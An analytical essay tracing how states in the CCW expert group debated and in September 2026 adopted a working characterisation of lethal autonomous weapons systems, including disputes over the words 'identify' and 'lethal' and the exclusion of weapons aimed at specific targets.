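The United States had taken the opposite view in November 2017. It considered a working definition unnecessary for the group and its absence "no impediment", because the law of war already regulates the use of any weapon. Austria, Brazil and Chile were also ready to proceed without a definition, but they wanted a treaty. In August 2018 they proposed a mandate to negotiate one that would keep the critical functions of LAWS under "meaningful human control". The proposed mandate does not define the weapons, which suggests that negotiators would have defined them during the talks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) had already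 written in its briefing for the April session that negotiators would finalise the exact wording of legal definitions.

However, this mandate implied a position on which weapons count as LAWS. It named the critical functions, which Russia had refused to treat as the core of a definition. It also makes sense only if LAWS can include weapons that remain under human control. If the term covers only weapons without human control, as in several of the nine descriptions, an instrument to ensure that control would amount to a ban.

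In August, Estonia and Finland submitted a joint paper on categorising LAWS from a technical and legal perspective. Finland's 2017 idea of categorising components of autonomy had been a middle position between the two camps.

### Delay, vagueness and narrow readings

Since the group's first session, critics had accused it of wasting time. Defense One (2017) wrote that the way the November meeting was run made progress towards a definition nearly impossible, and that several participants thought this served Russia's interests. DIIS warned that regulation would keep lagging behind the technology unless states regulated the critical functions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that at the April session France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law. A long discussion of characteristics did these states very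 little harm. But they could also have used the consensus rule to block a definition, so starting with one would probably not have been faster.

The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Gill argued in his 2020 article that the definition could have been a "showstopper", and that an early one, written while the technology was still developing, might have left out possible routes to such weapons. He also recalled that definitions in earlier disarmament talks had risked creating exemptions for particular countries, and that the CCW's negotiations on cluster munitions had failed in 2011. These are good reasons not to rush. But he also claimed that the group had built common ground on the concepts and characteristics an eventual definition would require. Paragraph 22 offers little support for this beyond its point on the human element.

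In the same article, Gill describes the lack of an agreed definition of cyber weapons as a barrier to progress on legal norms, which is close to what Russia argued about LAWS. This is compatible with his defence of a "principles-first approach" if principles can come before a definition but binding rules cannot. He favours that approach because it lets states accumulate agreements without committing to a particular framework, though he accepts the criticism that principles need a clear link to practice and accountability. His plan for the next stage had three parts: the principles, shared practices on weapons reviews and human-machine interaction that each state would implement itself, and a regular discussion of technology. This plan does not need a precise definition, but a prohibition would, because a state must know which weapons it has to give up.

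The method allowed very narrow readings, such as China's. Lawfare noted that China's April paper characterised autonomous weapons "very narrowly, with many exclusions". Two of its five features, indiscriminate effect and the impossibility of termination, are especially restrictive if a weapon must have all five. IHL already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon they could never stop. China also told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. A ban that covered only the use of weapons with all five features would add almost nothing to existing law. Paragraph 22 does not exclude China's list, and China (2022) later used similar features to describe "unacceptable" weapons.

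The best reply to this objection is that a definition adopted in 2018 would also have needed China's and Russia's consent. It might well have been just as narrow, and states would then have struggled to widen it. Under paragraph 22, China's list had no more authority than the ICRC's definition or Switzerland's.

States also disagreed about what the group should do next. Some wanted to keep the existing mandate, Germany proposed adding a focus on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document", and Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted negotiations. The group recommended ten more days of meetings in 2019, though it eventually met for seven. Its recommendation included neither Germany's addition nor a mandate to negotiate.

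## From the 2018 lists to the characterisation adopted in September 2026

The group met again in 2019 under a new chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, and kept characterisation on its agenda. Its report that year went further than paragraph 22, in which states had only asked in 2018 for more study of autonomy in the targeting cycle. States now agreed that the role of autonomous functions in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was among the essential characteristics of the systems under discussion. The 2026 text names the same three functions, although the "or" in the 2019 report left open whether a weapon needed one of them or all three.

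Under the eleventh guiding principle, added the same year, human-machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle and should ensure that any use complies with international law. How much interaction a weapon needs depends partly on the context of use and partly on "the characteristics and capabilities of the weapons system as a whole". States now had an agreed reason to consider a weapon's features, because those features affect how much people have to do. The principle sets no minimum level of human control. The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven principles later in 2019, as Digital Watch records.

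The group added little to the wording over the next four years. Under the mandate in the United Nations (2022) report on that year's session, the group was to build on its earlier "recommendations and conclusions". In 2023 states agreed that a characterisation should take account of future developments in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Gill had given much the same reason in 2020 for not fixing a definition early.

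At the end of 2023 the parties gave the group the more demanding task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or something weaker. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired this work from 2024 to 2026.

In May 2024, between that year's two formal sessions, delegations discussed two working characterisations. The first, a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, closely matches the description in Annex III of the 2018 report that followed the ICRC's definition. The second, a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means", closely matches Russia's description in the same annex. Neither mentions self-learning or an understanding of higher-level intent, which had figured prominently in April 2018.

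The choice between the two wordings mattered for weapons already in service. For example, the anti-tank munitions discussed in 2018 fit the first wording but not Russia's 2018 version of the second.

### The rolling text

In den Bosch circulated the first rolling text, which contained "a working characterization of LAWS", in July 2024. Later versions developed the first of the two candidates. Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the November 2024 version, on which the group had provisionally reached consensus, and GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. Sari (2026), a working paper by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on target selection, quotes a later draft. The table compares key phrases from these versions with those in the report adopted in September 2026.

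| Version | Make-up of the system | Functions | Without intervention by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination" | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "a human user" |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "identify, select, and engage" | "a human operator" |
| 2026 draft | "functionally integrated technological components" | "identify, select, and engage" | "a human operating the system" |
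| September 2026 | components "operating together" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "a human being operating the system" |

Delegations argued over nearly all of these changes, though most look minor. The longest disputes were over "identify" and over "lethal", a word that stayed in the title throughout.

### The dispute over "identify"

On 3 March 2025 Israel asked the group to make the three functions "cumulative", and said that Singapore, South Korea and others had made the same request. Here, "cumulative" means that a weapon must perform all three functions together to count as a LAWS. This meaning is unrelated to Gill's cumulative approach, which left open how many features a weapon must have.

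In United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate, Israel gave the example of a common homing missile. A person launches it towards a specific target, which the missile finds on the way by a signal it recognises. The missile identifies and engages the target, but a human has selected it. Israel said that such munitions had existed for decades and raised no real issue of autonomy. It also wanted the word "independently" before "identify", to exclude precision-guided munitions generally.

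The ICRC worried about a different weapon, one whose users had loaded the target profile themselves. It understood "identify" as drawing up a general profile or list of targets to feed into a system, and "select" as matching a particular person or object against that profile. If a weapon had to do both, this one would fall outside the characterisation, even if it then chose and struck each target on its own. Sierra Leone shared this concern and attributed similar points to Ireland, Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland. The ICRC, Brazil and Austria asked supporters of the cumulative reading which systems they meant to exclude.

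Much of this was a disagreement about what "identify" means. For example, a loitering munition that hunts for a type of radar its crew has chosen performs all three functions if "identify" means recognising the radar's signal in flight, so Israel's wording covers it. The munition falls outside that wording if "identify" means deciding what kind of thing to attack, because the crew has already done that.

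The December 2025 text required all three functions, as Israel and its supporters wanted. In den Bosch had restored "identify" after an earlier draft omitted it. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports the January meeting at which he explained this to observers. A sub-paragraph gave the ICRC protection against the narrowest reading of the list by adding that a system stays within the characterisation when a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

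The homing missile still had to be dealt with, and by the summer of 2026 the draft had a further sentence excluding systems directed at a specific target, or group of targets, that people had determined. Germany referred to the exclusion of "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance from the operator after launch. In the debate on 31 August, Ireland called the sentence a loophole (United Nations, 2026). It argued that the longer a system operates and the further it travels, the less the operator's original judgement about the target can be relied on. This is a serious objection, because a missile that flies for thirty seconds and a drone that searches for six hours could both be launched with a "specific" target. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack.

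The draft used the phrase "specific group of targets". Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" because the draft wording might let a machine choose individuals from a broad category. The ICRC, Panama and Colombia also favoured the change. In den Bosch kept his word order but recorded that the phrase covers a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system remains within the characterisation.

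### The dispute over "lethal"

Supporters of deleting "lethal" relied on the 2018 argument that IHL also covers injuries and damage to objects. In March 2025 the ICRC named Pakistan, Finland, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Sierra Leone and the Philippines among these supporters. As a fallback, the ICRC proposed explaining the word broadly, to cover the ability to injure or kill people and to damage, destroy or neutralise objects. Several Latin American states found that acceptable.

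Israel wanted to keep the word "lethal" and leave it undefined. It cited the group's mandate and warned that including non-lethal force would bring in law enforcement, which lies outside the CCW. It also thought that states disagreed too much about the meaning of lethality to settle it in time. This last argument resembles the 2017 case for characterisation, that a group bound by consensus may get further by leaving a term open, though here it also favoured the narrower result.

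The December 2025 text kept the word "lethal" but dropped its explanation, so it followed neither side completely. A sub-paragraph provided instead that a LAWS still meets the characterisation even if someone can use it without loss of life, for example to damage objects or cause injury. This covers a weapon that can kill but that a commander uses against an empty radar station, though not a weapon that cannot kill.

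Some delegations still thought the main sentence did not emphasise lethality enough. In the last week of talks, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person". Ireland thought this would upset the balance with the sub-paragraph. New Zealand thought it would require a statement that "lethal" refers to what a weapon can do, regardless of what happens in a particular use. According to a United Nations transcript, Japan agreed with the United Kingdom that "with lethal force" would not limit the scope to systems that result in loss of life. States willing to support that phrase therefore expected it to have different effects.

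### The text of paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 was one of the last to be settled. On Thursday 3 September, in den Bosch asked delegations to leave it alone because he was "still doing some thinking" about it, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. States adopted the report late on Friday night.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes the adopted wording. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon, or several, combined with technological components "operating together". The system is capable of finding, choosing and attacking a target without intervention by "a human being operating the system", and of doing so in a way that "results in loss of life".

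Before the adoption, in den Bosch set out several understandings, which are recorded in a United Nations transcript. He called the paragraph a working characterisation. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the loss of life, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. No delegation disputed this when he invited comments. Like Gill's summaries, however, the statement has only the chair's authority, and a state could later read the paragraph differently.

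On his reading, the text settles some of the borderline cases that Gill had left open in April 2018. A manual override no longer excludes a weapon that can attack without anyone using the override. Setting clear parameters for a close-in defence gun doesn't exclude it either. C-RAM, the American system for destroying rockets and mortar shells, would therefore probably count if it could also pick out and shoot down something with people in it. If it could engage only projectiles, its status would depend on how literally one takes "results in loss of life". The hypothetical learning aircraft from the comparison of the four approaches more clearly qualifies, regardless of its learning, because it can choose and destroy vehicles with people inside.

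The anti-tank munitions are harder to classify. A gunner who fires them at a particular column of tanks may have determined a "specific group of targets". If the gunner fires them into an area where tanks are likely to be, the munitions select targets within a class. The characterisation could therefore exclude a shell in the first attack and include the same shell in the second, even though it is supposed to depend on capability. Delegations could argue about this for a long time.

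### Whether the consensus hides disagreement

Sari calls the formula a "mixed success" because it describes the systems in detail but leaves important questions unresolved. The first concerns the phrase "operating together". Under the earlier phrase, "functionally integrated", a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the system, because the battery can fire without that data. In den Bosch said that the new phrase conveyed the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently, but Sari doubts this.

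The doubt is reasonable for networked weapons. One sensor may detect a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. The parts can change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance which of them make up the weapon system. Sari adds that, since the test is capability, a sensor might count merely because it could feed a targeting process. States might then have to review it as a weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. It is unclear whether states intended this.

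Sierra Leone had, however, given a reason for looser wording in March 2025, when it warned that "integrated combination" could suggest a single physical unit and miss systems whose parts are spread out. Wording broad enough to cover those systems will also cover some equipment that few people would call a weapon.

States that had accepted the characterisation also disagreed openly about how it should be used. Turkey joined the consensus but placed on record that the characterisation is descriptive and that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument. At the preparatory meeting for the next Review Conference, Russia welcomed the report and said that its position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. According to a United Nations transcript of that meeting, Austria regretted deletions that a few delegations had demanded at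 the last minute, but it wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for negotiations. Italy, which had wanted a definition in 2017, announced agreement on "the basic elements for defining" the weapons (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026).

The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, did not settle the characterisation's use either. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" after Russia refused the word "negotiate". The work may run until 2028, and the group is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

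### What can be traced to 2018

Some wording from Gill's time reached the later texts. In 2018 states agreed on paragraph 22 "without prejudice to any future understanding on characterization", and the December 2025 draft qualifies its own description with nearly the same reservation. The draft also repeats, almost word for word, the second guiding principle's rule that accountability cannot pass to machines and its instruction to consider this across a weapon's entire life cycle. These matches are too close to be accidental, but diplomats attach similar reservations to many texts, and the rule about machines comes from the guiding principles, which never depended on a characterisation.

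The successive mandates also provide a formal link, because they required the group to build on its earlier conclusions. Those conclusions include paragraph 22 but not Annex III, which was Gill's own summary.

It is harder to show that the method carried over, though there is some evidence for it. Gill had asked delegations not to let a characterisation prejudge the rules. In March 2025 the ICRC defended a broad characterisation on the ground that a later part of the text would prohibit only certain systems and restrict the rest. Several features that states had once proposed as marks of a LAWS accordingly turned up among the rules:

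- One description of April 2018 was a weapon outside the chain of command, and the December 2025 draft asks states to keep LAWS under a responsible chain of command.
- Another was a system that learns by itself after launch. The draft asks states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- China had treated the impossibility of termination as a defining feature. Under the draft, states should make sure that they can deactivate a LAWS in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

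This arrangement fits Gill's idea well, but he was not its only possible source. Davison described the ICRC's own definition in similar terms in 2017, and the ICRC then pressed for that arrangement in the rolling text, so the ICRC's role in the outcome is easier to document than Gill's.

The central words are older than the group. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition to a 2012 text of the US Department of Defense, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the predominant view as selecting and engaging targets without human input at the time. The ICRC's definition contains the same two functions. Gill listed a description of this kind in his annex in August 2018, but as one of nine and without favouring it. States could have proposed it again in 2024 even if he had never made a list, and Russia did bring its own competing wording back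 to later talks.

The four approaches have no recognisable counterpart in the rolling text. Excluding weapons aimed at specific targets resembles the "via negativa" of the separative approach, in which states first agree on what LAWS are not. However, states reached that exclusion through arguments about homing missiles and fire-and-forget weapons, not by sorting features according to the purposes of the CCW.

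In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that his first rolling text had drawn on states' proposals from 2024 and on the group's previous work, without singling out any year. The British delegate, commenting on the near-final draft, measured the group's progress "since 2019 and 2023". The 2019 report included the ten principles from Gill's chairmanship, so that starting point still takes in his work. But states first agreed in 2019, after he had left the chair, to call identifying, selecting or engaging a target an essential characteristic.
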